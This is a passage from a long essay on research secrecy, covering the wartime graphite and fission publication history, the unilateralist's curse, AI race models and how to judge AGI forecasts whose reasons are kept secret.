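Bothe was badly wrong about pure carbon but much closer about the graphite he tested. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. He burned a sample and measured the ash to see how much the impurities absorbed, without knowing that much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi had run the same test two weeks earlier, and the missing boron puzzled his team too. Fermi's 1940 value of 3.0 was close to the truth, but Park and colleagues think he almost certainly got it through errors in his experiment.

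Publishing the figure would still have given Bothe a reason to suspect his sample. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3.0 from theory, so the published figure and the prediction would both have contradicted Bothe's. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron impurity within a few months anyway, and the German army knew about it when reviewing the project in February 1942. The army rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

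The Americans had found a way to make graphite pure enough for a reactor. A company in Pennsylvania used an unusually clean coke from a nearby oil refinery, and physicists visited it in the winter of 1941–42. They then got the highest wartime priority for graphite, had the manufacturer run its furnaces hotter and longer, and had workers' clothes washed in soap without boron. Fermi's first reactor ran on 2 December 1942. Germany had no such coke. Siemens had used petroleum coke from America until the supply stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were short of coke of every kind.

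Historians agree that the Americans withheld their graphite measurement and that Germany dropped graphite after its own measurements. They disagree about whether the American result would have changed the German decision. It might have started the search for purer graphite a year earlier, when the project had more support. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940, but this would not have been enough, since the Americans planned on about 250 tons for their first reactor. On this evidence, the secrecy probably delayed Germany very little, although Pegram could not have known that and had little to lose by withholding the result.

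The secret may also have delayed some allies. Weart notes that British scientists considered carbon an unlikely choice, and that the American result could have changed the direction of their work.

### What the missing papers gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and had classified the research, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one, as Scientific Russia recounts. In 1940 the *Physical Review* had published his discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books reports the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin's view that the lack of any American response to it helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was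 under way.

Flerov could draw this conclusion because he knew the field. Many people had been publishing on fission, the subject was obviously important, and they had all stopped at about the same time. He learned that well-informed people thought a bomb worth trying, though nothing about how to build one. That is useful to a government deciding whether to spend money. Breit's committee might have hidden more by allowing a steady supply of dull papers, though writing them would have taken scientists' time.

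The inference can also go wrong. Vaniver's other example is the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified as a way to save money, although the sums did not add up. On Vaniver's account, Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready when that use came to light. No such use existed, but Vaniver argued that if one had, the planners might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they did not. A strange public strategy can therefore reveal a hidden technical reason, or lead rivals to spend heavily looking for one that doesn't exist.

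For the researcher, the danger depends on what people expect her to publish. Nobody will notice her silence if she has never published on her two techniques, but a rival may wonder why if she is known for work on one of them and suddenly stops. It is even easier to notice when a whole laboratory stops publishing on a topic.

### Spies, and the secret that Hiroshima revealed

It is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered. A year earlier, Maslov (1941) had proposed military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relying mostly on papers published abroad. Soviet intelligence also obtained the British report on the bomb, almost certainly from John Cairncross, according to David Holloway, quoted in The New York Review of Books. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a critical review of Holloway's history, says that Lavrenti Beria, head of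 the secret police, first drew Stalin's attention to the Allied plans in early 1942.

Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Knowing that the Allies were building a bomb did not make him hurry. In September 1944 the programme's scientific director, Kurchatov, complained to Beria that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory". Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* dates the crash programme to after Hiroshima, which showed everyone that a bomb could be built. Information from the spy Klaus Fuchs helped with the design. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949 (National Security Archive, 2019), about four years after the first American one.

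Secrecy probably accounts for only part of the four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests, since the Soviet Union also had to decide to make the effort and then obtain the uranium. Secrecy kept more from people without spies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has remarked that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Vannevar Bush, who had done more than anyone to get the American project started, wrote to President Truman in September 1945 that America could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He thought the secret of the bomb lay mainly in details of construction and manufacturing.

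### How far the analogy goes

Vaniver was right that talking about feasibility had drawbacks. The French paper of April 1939 revealed no design, but it prompted scientists to write to their governments. Private judgments about feasibility were also poor, however. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, and Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. American officials changed their minds about the bomb only when British scientists shared their reasoning. Vaniver accepted a version of this point, saying that private discussion is much better than none because somebody may already have tried to combine two ideas and failed.

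Szilard also had few people to persuade. In March 1939 only groups in Paris and at Columbia were running the decisive experiment, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. AI has thousands of capable researchers, who can post papers online without anyone's approval, so those who now propose review before publication would have no such office to rely on.

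Physical bottlenecks also helped. A German physicist who learned everything Fermi knew would still have lacked pure graphite, and a bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium, which took huge factories to make. AI needs computing power, which is also expensive and limited. But companies already own a great deal of it and can switch it from one method to another, whereas nobody could convert a steelworks to make plutonium. A new method may also reduce the computing power required. The sooner a laboratory could run a researcher's idea on the machines it already has, the more her silence matters, and the less she can count on a shortage to keep others from using the idea if she talks.

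Breit's censorship began without state enforcement, but it had to work that way only briefly. Wellerstein describes a gradual change from self-censorship to review by journals, then to civilian government secrecy and, by 1943, to military secrecy. The people who began the censorship expected it to be temporary. An AI company can already use contracts to stop an employee from telling its rivals about her work, but those contracts don't help a researcher who wants to keep her idea from the company.

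The physicists who kept quiet in 1940 wanted a bomb, or at least wanted their own side to have it before Hitler. Szilard held back papers while asking Roosevelt's officials for money to go faster, and even a few months' delay in Germany helped him if America kept working. The biggest difference with AI is that someone who thinks superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it gains nothing from delaying one laboratory while another carries on. Joliot's objection is harder for her to answer than it was for Szilard, because the pact has to cover her own side too.

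## When a private choice becomes a shared norm

Joliot would accept a pact only if it covered every laboratory likely to work on fission, and simple arithmetic supports him. On the earlier estimate, a researcher with twenty rivals delays publication of her idea by about a year if she keeps quiet, because one of the twenty will soon find it and publish. If eighteen of them would keep quiet too, only two might publish, and her silence delays publication by about ten years. If all twenty would keep quiet, nobody publishes the idea, although a finder who works at a laboratory may still use it there. Each person's silence is worth more when others are silent, so someone who counts only what her own silence achieves will undervalue a rule that everyone follows.

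Researchers often defend publishing by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should set this argument aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for people writing a rule, but worse for a researcher whose colleagues ignore it, since she gives up credit and feedback for a delay of one year instead of the ten that would follow if everyone complied.

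A rule also has to work for people with bad judgment. If each person who has an idea may decide alone whether to publish it, whoever most favours publishing decides for all of them.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that groups act too often when any member can act alone, even if all the members want what is best for everyone. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

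Suppose ten researchers have the same idea, and publishing it would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each estimates that value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if her estimate is above zero. That takes an error above +1, which has a probability of 16%. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten stay silent is 0.841 to the tenth power, or 18%, so the probability that at least one publishes is 82%.

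In general, if *V* is the true value, *N* the number of people and *F* the cumulative distribution of their errors, the probability that somebody acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. In this example, it is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Very harmful ideas are less likely to be released. At a value of −3, the probability is only about 1% with ten people, but it rises to 13% with a hundred.

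None of the ten is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic one decides whether the idea is published. If they instead averaged their estimates and published only when the average was positive, they would release the harmful idea less than one time in a thousand.

The calculation assumes that people make independent mistakes. Ten friends who read the same forum may all make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, the probability would stay at 16% however many friends there were, but averaging their opinions would not help.

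Bostrom and colleagues give real cases. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that fission could cause an enormous explosion. He told nobody until war broke out, and then confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project, but that gives Rotblat too much credit, since Thomson had already gone to the government after Joliot's paper in April. They think it may be too early to judge either decision. They are surer about Thomas Austin's decision to release a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting.

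### Leaving it to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the bias. If the ten researchers can talk, they can share their evidence and may come to agree.

A researcher who can't talk to the others can still correct for the curse. Bidders at an auction have the same problem because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder bids less than her own estimate. Similarly, the researcher should ask what publishing is worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. When good and bad ideas are equally common and the errors are as large as the real differences between ideas, Bostrom and colleagues find that two people should each publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. Four people who follow this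 rule release the harmful idea 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still release an idea worth +1 about 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a problem for every kind of agent.

People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote or, where a vote is impossible, follow the result they would expect from one. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though that person could still make mistakes.

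The table shows how often ten researchers get it wrong under different rules, with the same errors as before.

| Who decides | A harmful idea (−1) gets out | A useful idea (+1) stays secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone may publish | 82% | Almost never |
| One chosen person | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of at least six | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| The average of all ten estimates | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Anyone may veto | Almost never | 82% |

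Voters have to know what they are voting on, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that sharing the information may be the act in dispute. If a researcher is the only person with an idea and asks nine others whether to publish it, ten people can now publish it. Unless all nine respect the result, her precaution may raise the chance of a harmful release from 16% towards 82%.

The remedies that need no discussion also have problems. To choose the right threshold, she has to know roughly how many others have the idea, but she may not know whether she is alone or one of twenty. She can instead imagine how the others would vote, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

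A group can sometimes get around this by agreeing on a rule before anyone has a secret. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss whether it was safe. The pause lasted until February 1975, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar. Nobody had to reveal a dangerous result to take part. AI researchers could likewise agree now on who should review any method that makes training ten times cheaper. But such a rule covers only the kinds of discovery that people anticipated, and the researcher's two techniques might not fit any of them.

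Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Many people we now admire acted against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most others with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction, and that scientists today, who win prizes for being first, need that correction less. That seems right for academic scientists, but less clear for employees with confidentiality agreements, who already have strong reasons not to speak.

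### When anyone can say no

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. Here publishing would do good, with a value of +1, but any of the ten can stop it. Each objects with a probability of 16%, so the work stays secret 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

A community that values silence is in real danger of letting its most pessimistic members decide what gets published. Suppose a researcher finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and suspects that the same method might slightly improve training. She shows it to ten colleagues and decides not to publish it if any of them is worried. That feels modest and careful, but it lets a single worried colleague stop publication. The more people she asks, the less likely she is to publish, whatever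 the method is worth. She would do better to ask for all ten opinions before deciding.

In 1939, Joliot illustrated both sides of the curse by publishing against the wishes of others and vetoing a pact that needed everyone's agreement.

### Who learns more from a publication

Different readers do different things with a publication, so treating publishing as simply good or bad, as we have so far, is a simplification. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps people who would misuse a technology more than it helps those trying to stop them. They leave out the other benefits of open science and the effects of a race.

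Publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the result anyway or cannot use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the problem, a good defence exists, and they can get people to adopt it.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A company can often write a patch in a few weeks and send it to every user automatically, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Computer security therefore has a strong tradition of disclosure, which *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) supports with a game-theoretic model. But the tradition doesn't transfer well to all fields. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker. They also describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice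 on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

A method that could help build superintelligence looks more like a centrifuge design than a software flaw, because there is no defence people could install once they heard about it. Publishing the method would most help well-funded laboratories that have the computers but have missed the idea. Releasing a trained model instead helps those who could not afford to train one.

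*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines that second case, in which a laboratory must decide whether to release a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If the laboratory withholds them, others have to find a substitute by stealing the weights, copying the model's answers or waiting for a rival's release. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find one at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years, respectively. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it therefore adds more to the defenders' abilities than to the adversaries'.

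Commey does not conclude that laboratories should release everything. Release also reaches casual criminals who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can take the weights back. If defenders are faster than adversaries, the comparison reverses. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds nearly four times as much to adversaries as to defenders. A laboratory could also give the model to selected defenders first, but this works only if they can act quickly. If defenders deploy protections at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

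Commey compared four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping control in 18%, and releasing with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share for keeping control rose from 8% to 32%. The model helps identify what to measure, but it can't settle whether to release a particular system.

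Some of this applies to ideas as well as weights. A researcher who withholds an idea should also ask whom she is delaying. Suppose each laboratory would find it at an average rate of once a year, and each independent safety researcher once every ten years. After a year, 37% of the laboratories but 90% of the safety researchers would still lack it, so her silence would mostly keep it from the people she wants to help. This matters only if they could do something useful with it. Once she publishes an idea, she also can't take it back, just as a laboratory can't recall weights it has released.

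Other parts do not carry over from weights to ideas. A company can keep its weights on its own computers, let customers use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. It cannot let people use an idea without telling them what it is, and nobody can build safeguards into an idea. The company can still tell trusted safety researchers first, but any of them could then publish it. Weights can also be used immediately, whereas someone has to test an idea and pay for the training. An idea is therefore less dangerous than weights in most people's hands, but not in a large laboratory's.

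### Knowing how far rivals have got

Laboratories racing each other may care about rivals' progress even when they learn nothing about methods. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found, surprisingly, that knowing about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

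If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to do this. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
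| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is safest in both rows, but it requires teams not to know their own capability, which no team can easily choose. Whether full or private information is safer depends on the circumstances. Full information can be safer when teams dislike each other less and differ little in capability.

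In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) objected to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, and added luck. In their version, a lead of 0.3 might give a 57% or a 95% chance of winning, depending on how decisive small leads are. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger only when small leads nearly decide the race. Otherwise, public information is safer than private information.

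Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect small leads to be decisive when a technology improves on an existing one, and luck to matter more when teams are searching through many ideas for one that works. So announcing progress is riskier if superintelligence needs only larger versions of today's systems than if it needs an ingredient nobody has found. In a plain summary of their paper, they warn against changing one's mind too much because of any one model, including theirs.

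Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dropped a different assumption of the earlier models, that teams choose only once. Their two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and if either firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race, and when it is high, the leader holds back. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

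Secrecy makes restraint harder here by making cheating more tempting. A firm that can hide its progress for some months can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about what firms have built but not yet released. Such openness reveals no methods. OpenAI, for example, published internal training figures in November 2026.

### Sharing the methods themselves

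Bostrom's main worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* was that publishing methods narrows the gap between laboratories. If everyone has the same algorithms, laboratories differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead in the final stages of development. Suppose a finished system still needs six months of work to make it safe. A laboratory two years ahead can wait, but one a month ahead would lose its lead by waiting. Similarly, a laboratory would need a large lead to use a safety method that makes its system a hundred times slower without being overtaken.

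Bostrom distinguishes a rule that forces all companies to share their methods from one laboratory's choice to share. The rule could slow progress, because companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from it. If one laboratory shares its methods for altruistic reasons, progress probably speeds up, because the others keep their incentives and also get the ideas.

He also thought laboratories should share safety techniques and be open about their goals. In his view, openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about science and code matters less early on, because the information will have spread by the time it is dangerous. A laboratory could start open and become secretive later, but then it could not credibly promise to share the benefits of its final system.

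In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about methods. Gan considered three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, from the time AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that reaches that end point earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory ruins all three.

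Extra time helps because safety knowledge accumulates. In this model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three laboratories and Gan's figures of 0.25% for *r*, 0.075 for *κ* and 0.5 for *π*, the threshold is about 8.3%, nearly all of it from the prize term.

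If every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps a laboratory win the prize and the second term disappears. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward, so each weighs the whole danger against the whole saving in time, and *Nr* falls to *r*. A rule that set one pace for all three would give the same result.

| | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
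| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret research, with a prize for speed | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Secret research, with no prize for speed | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common pace, or immediate full publication | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate how the model works and do not estimate the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common pace lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. To reach 69 months, the laboratories would have to cut research to 0.06% of their computing power, and the model leaves out what customers would pay them in the meantime.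 Gan also assumes that safety spending is fixed and that laboratories can't change their pace along the way. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, they would have no reason to slow down.

Gan says that real publication would fall short in several ways. A delay before publishing gives the discoverer a head start. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read the findings too. Laboratories may also keep some of their research private, which brings back the race between them. This last problem matters a great deal for a single researcher. If she publishes her pair of techniques while the laboratories keep their other secrets, they can still race each other, now with her techniques as well.

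Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less than a rule. If one of the three laboratories in Gan's model slows to the common pace, the others cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three kept to that pace.

A laboratory could also trade some of its methods for a rival's restraint. In the model of *IAEA Solution* (2022), a leader shares part of its technology with a rival that agrees to hold back on the most dangerous work. This exchange can succeed even when neither side can check that the other is complying, though in some cases only if the leader is neither too close to its rival nor too far ahead.

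These race models differ on whether a laboratory can still win by hurrying once everyone has the same information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it can win by cutting safety, and Bostrom expects less careful laboratories to do this. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, whether hurrying works depends on luck. Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond before the lead grows large, and Gan assumes that nobody can get ahead. Gan's assumption is hard to accept while some laboratories have far more computing power than others, because the one with the most could use a published method first.

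## Whether to believe a forecast whose reasons are secret

A laboratory that hides its methods can still say publicly how soon it expects superintelligence, and outsiders then have to judge the forecast without seeing the reasons for it. In a 2019 essay on this problem, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, describes an AI organisation that claims artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons are secret, and that sharing them would help people build AGI even sooner.

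A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought he had gone straight to the most likely explanation. (The essay does not name the organisation, but some readers assumed it was MIRI, which had made secrecy its default by then.)

### Reasons to say that AGI is near

Taylor's main argument is that people who want funding have a reason to predict early success, because a project is worth more if it might succeed soon. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the Human Brain Project 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure.

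Fear of a rival can also attract funding. In 1982 Japan began a large government programme, the Fifth Generation project, to build intelligent computers. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department started a big programme. The Japanese project missed many of its goals. Some American computer scientists later said privately that their colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get more money from Washington.

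Taylor also thought that the way AI researchers treated critics protected optimistic forecasts. When Gary Marcus repeated his complaint that deep learning could not reason properly, several researchers replied that everyone already knew this, or that he should offer a solution instead of criticising. If critics must bring their own plan for AGI, every criticism comes with a new reason to expect AGI soon. Zachary Lipton, one of those quoted, replied that the quotation lacked context and that he was more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon.

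Scott Alexander, whose essay gave the virtue of silence its name, disliked Taylor's use of the word "scam". Taylor did not think that most of the people involved were consciously lying, only that their reasoning was biased towards what suited them. Alexander said Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she had some bias, like everyone else. Taylor answered that Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme would have worked the same way however much he admitted to himself about what he was doing.

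A liar and a sincere but biased person can do the same damage, but the difference matters to someone trying to find out whether secret reasons are any good. A liar has no argument to show, but a biased person does, and a careful reviewer might find the mistake in it.

Alexander also objected that Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits. He thought one could write an equally convincing essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Taylor disagreed. Another reader suggested reasons for a bias towards long timelines: many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and they thought it more respectable to say that AGI was far away. A third reader noted that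 non-profits and universities also benefit from describing a technology as dangerous, because they sell advice about it.

Because speakers have many conflicting motives, a listener can't learn much from motives alone. Those motives are a good reason to put less weight on anyone's bare assertion, optimist or sceptic, and more on arguments that people can check, but this doesn't help when the arguments are secret.

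### What Alice can and cannot say

To defend people who keep their reasons secret, one commenter described an AI researcher called Alice, who has specific reasons for believing that a certain topic is dangerous to discuss. Nobody can follow those reasons without understanding the topic, so Alice can't share what she knows or explain why she can't share it.

Outsiders who don't already trust Alice may conclude that she is lying or fooling herself to gain status. If she is honest and right, they are punishing her for knowing something, and she can avoid that only by revealing what she should not reveal. The commenter also worried that if Alice expects people to demand her reasons, she may avoid research that would leave her with reasons she can't give, and there were already few safety researchers.

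(The commenter had no connection with MIRI or any similar organisation, and pointed this out because Taylor had said that the public has reason to distrust people who want it to know less about AI strategy.)

Taylor replied that Alice has more options than this. She can make an abstract argument that leaves out the technical details, or discuss historical or hypothetical cases. She can also tell her secret to Carol, whom both she and her listener Bob trust, and Carol can then tell Bob how dangerous it is. If Alice refuses all of these options, Taylor thought she might still be right, but that the chance was small enough for her to deserve some loss of reputation.

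Alice's defender reasonably asked people not to assume the worst. Bob can decline to believe Alice's forecast without thinking badly of her, just as a bank can refuse a loan to an honest person who has no papers. He treats her unfairly only if he trusts her less than he did before she mentioned a secret. Whether he should trust her less depends on what kind of people tend to say their reasons are secret.

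### How much a plea of secrecy should count

Imagine 100 people who say that AGI is near. Of these, 20 have a sound secret argument for it, and the other 80 have a bad argument or none. When someone asks for their reasons, 12 of the 20 (60%) plead secrecy, and so do 24 of the other 80 (30%). So 12 of the 36 people who plead secrecy, or 33%, have a sound argument.

In general, if *p* is the listener's starting probability, *a* the share of people with a sound argument who plead secrecy and *b* the share of people without one who do so, Bayes' rule gives

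*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose people with sound arguments are twice as likely as people without them to say that their reasons are secret. A listener who hears this claim should then raise their estimate that the speaker has sound arguments from 20% to 33%. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Plead secrecy if they have a sound argument | Plead secrecy if they don't | Chance that a person who pleads secrecy has one |
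| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 60% | 11% |

Taylor and Alice's defender disagree mostly about which row is right. If pleading secrecy is easy and has no downside, people with no secret will do it as often as people who have one, and the listener should stay at 20%. Taylor argues for the bottom row, on the grounds that honest people with good secrets can usually make their case some other way, so those who flatly refuse are more likely to have nothing. Nobody has measured these percentages, but the first row seems hard to defend for a field in which a secret can attract funding.

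The starting probability matters even more. In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant said that many AI researchers claim to have important secrets, and that without further evidence, outsiders should assume roughly zero chance that any particular one could produce AGI. If the listener starts at one in a thousand, a plea that doubles the odds raises that only to about two in a thousand. However, someone can have a good private reason to expect AGI within 20 years without knowing how to build it. For example, she might have seen an unreleased model do something surprising. A more modest claim like that is easier to believe than a claim to know how to build AGI.

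A secret reason, even a sound one, is only part of the basis for a forecast. Another commenter suggested that people who can't share their reasons should at least publish their probability distribution and say what percentage of it rests on views they won't disclose. They could then explain the rest, such as how long similar technologies have taken. The commenter thought this would have very little downside.

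Giving two forecasts, one that counts the secret reasons and one that leaves them out, would be more useful. The researcher with two techniques, for example, sees an even chance of superintelligence within four years. If she says that she would put it at 15% without her private reasons, a listener who trusts her public reasoning and sees a 20% chance that the secret argument is sound gets 22% (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 15). If her plea of secrecy raises that 20% to 33%, he gets about 27%. Her plea has then added about five percentage points to his forecast, whereas adopting her number would have added 28.

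Someone who appears to be making a forecast may only be planning for a possibility. Vaniver, then a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that a person may act on a 5% chance of Lyme disease because early treatment is so much better. Similarly, people who spend all their time on the possibility of AGI within ten years may not think it the most likely outcome. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he seemed to be planning for a period of 8 to 40 years, partly because there was very little he could do in less than 8. Someone who heard only about the planning could easily have mistaken it for a prediction.

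Vaniver added that a person might have five reasons for keeping a discussion private and be free to state only three, which would leave listeners with an incomplete case that looked complete. Asked for an example, Vaniver described a student who hopes to work for a government and hides an unpopular opinion. The student can't say "I am hiding my views on this subject" without giving something away. Taylor would not accept secrecy about the reasons for secrecy. If someone says a topic is dangerous and that even the abstract case for its being dangerous is too dangerous to discuss, Taylor would not believe them.

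The commenter who proposed publishing distributions pointed out that the more likely a person thinks she is to be wrong, the less harm she should expect from sharing her reasons. So people who feel certain of their arguments have the strongest case for keeping them secret, which also prevents colleagues from correcting their mistakes. A listener should therefore expect secret arguments to be worse, on average, than their owners think.

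### Evidence that gives nothing away

Participants in the later discussion suggested several ways to show that a secret exists without revealing it. The holder could demonstrate what the secret makes possible, have somebody else evaluate it privately, or do public work that is impressive in the same way the secret is supposed to be.

Private evaluation relies on someone like Taylor's Carol, and its value depends on how often she endorses bad arguments. Suppose Bob initially thinks there is a 33% chance that Alice's argument is sound. If Carol would endorse 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, her endorsement should raise his estimate to 67%. If she belongs to Alice's circle and would endorse 80% of sound arguments but half of unsound ones, it should rise only to 44%. Bob would therefore like Carol to be an expert who doubts that AGI is near. Alice may prefer someone who shares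 her fears, because a sceptical expert at a laboratory could take the idea and use it. Whoever Carol is, she might also leak the secret or decide to publish it.

A demonstration is more convincing than a record of public work, but it is also riskier because rivals learn from it that something works. A mathematician who has published several good theorems has earned some trust when she says she has another, but a good essay about the dangers of AI is weak evidence that its writer can predict when AGI will come.

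Alice could also make predictions. Suppose she names five results she expects within a year, and ordinary forecasters would have a 50% chance of being right about each, while someone with her secret would have an 80% chance. If all five come true, Bob's confidence that she has a real secret should rise from 33% to 84%. She would have to choose the predictions carefully, since predicting a sudden jump in one kind of ability would show rivals where to look. Bob also needs to know how many others tried and failed, because if 30 people without any secret each made five such predictions, one of them would probably get all five right by luck.

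Finally, she can fix the date of her argument without revealing it. She writes it down and publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text and that nobody can practically reverse. Years later she can release the text, and anyone can confirm that it gives the same code. This tells Bob nothing today, but it stops her from improving the argument afterwards. (It also stops her from quietly forgetting it, provided that people remember to ask.)

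Outsiders can check a published probability even if the forecaster never publishes the reasons. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. Years later, people on LessWrong argued about whether it would be strange for him still to say 50%. Once 2018 had passed without AGI, his figures implied a 44% chance by 2028 (the remaining 40 points out of 90). Staying at 50% would have meant only that he had seen slightly encouraging progress.

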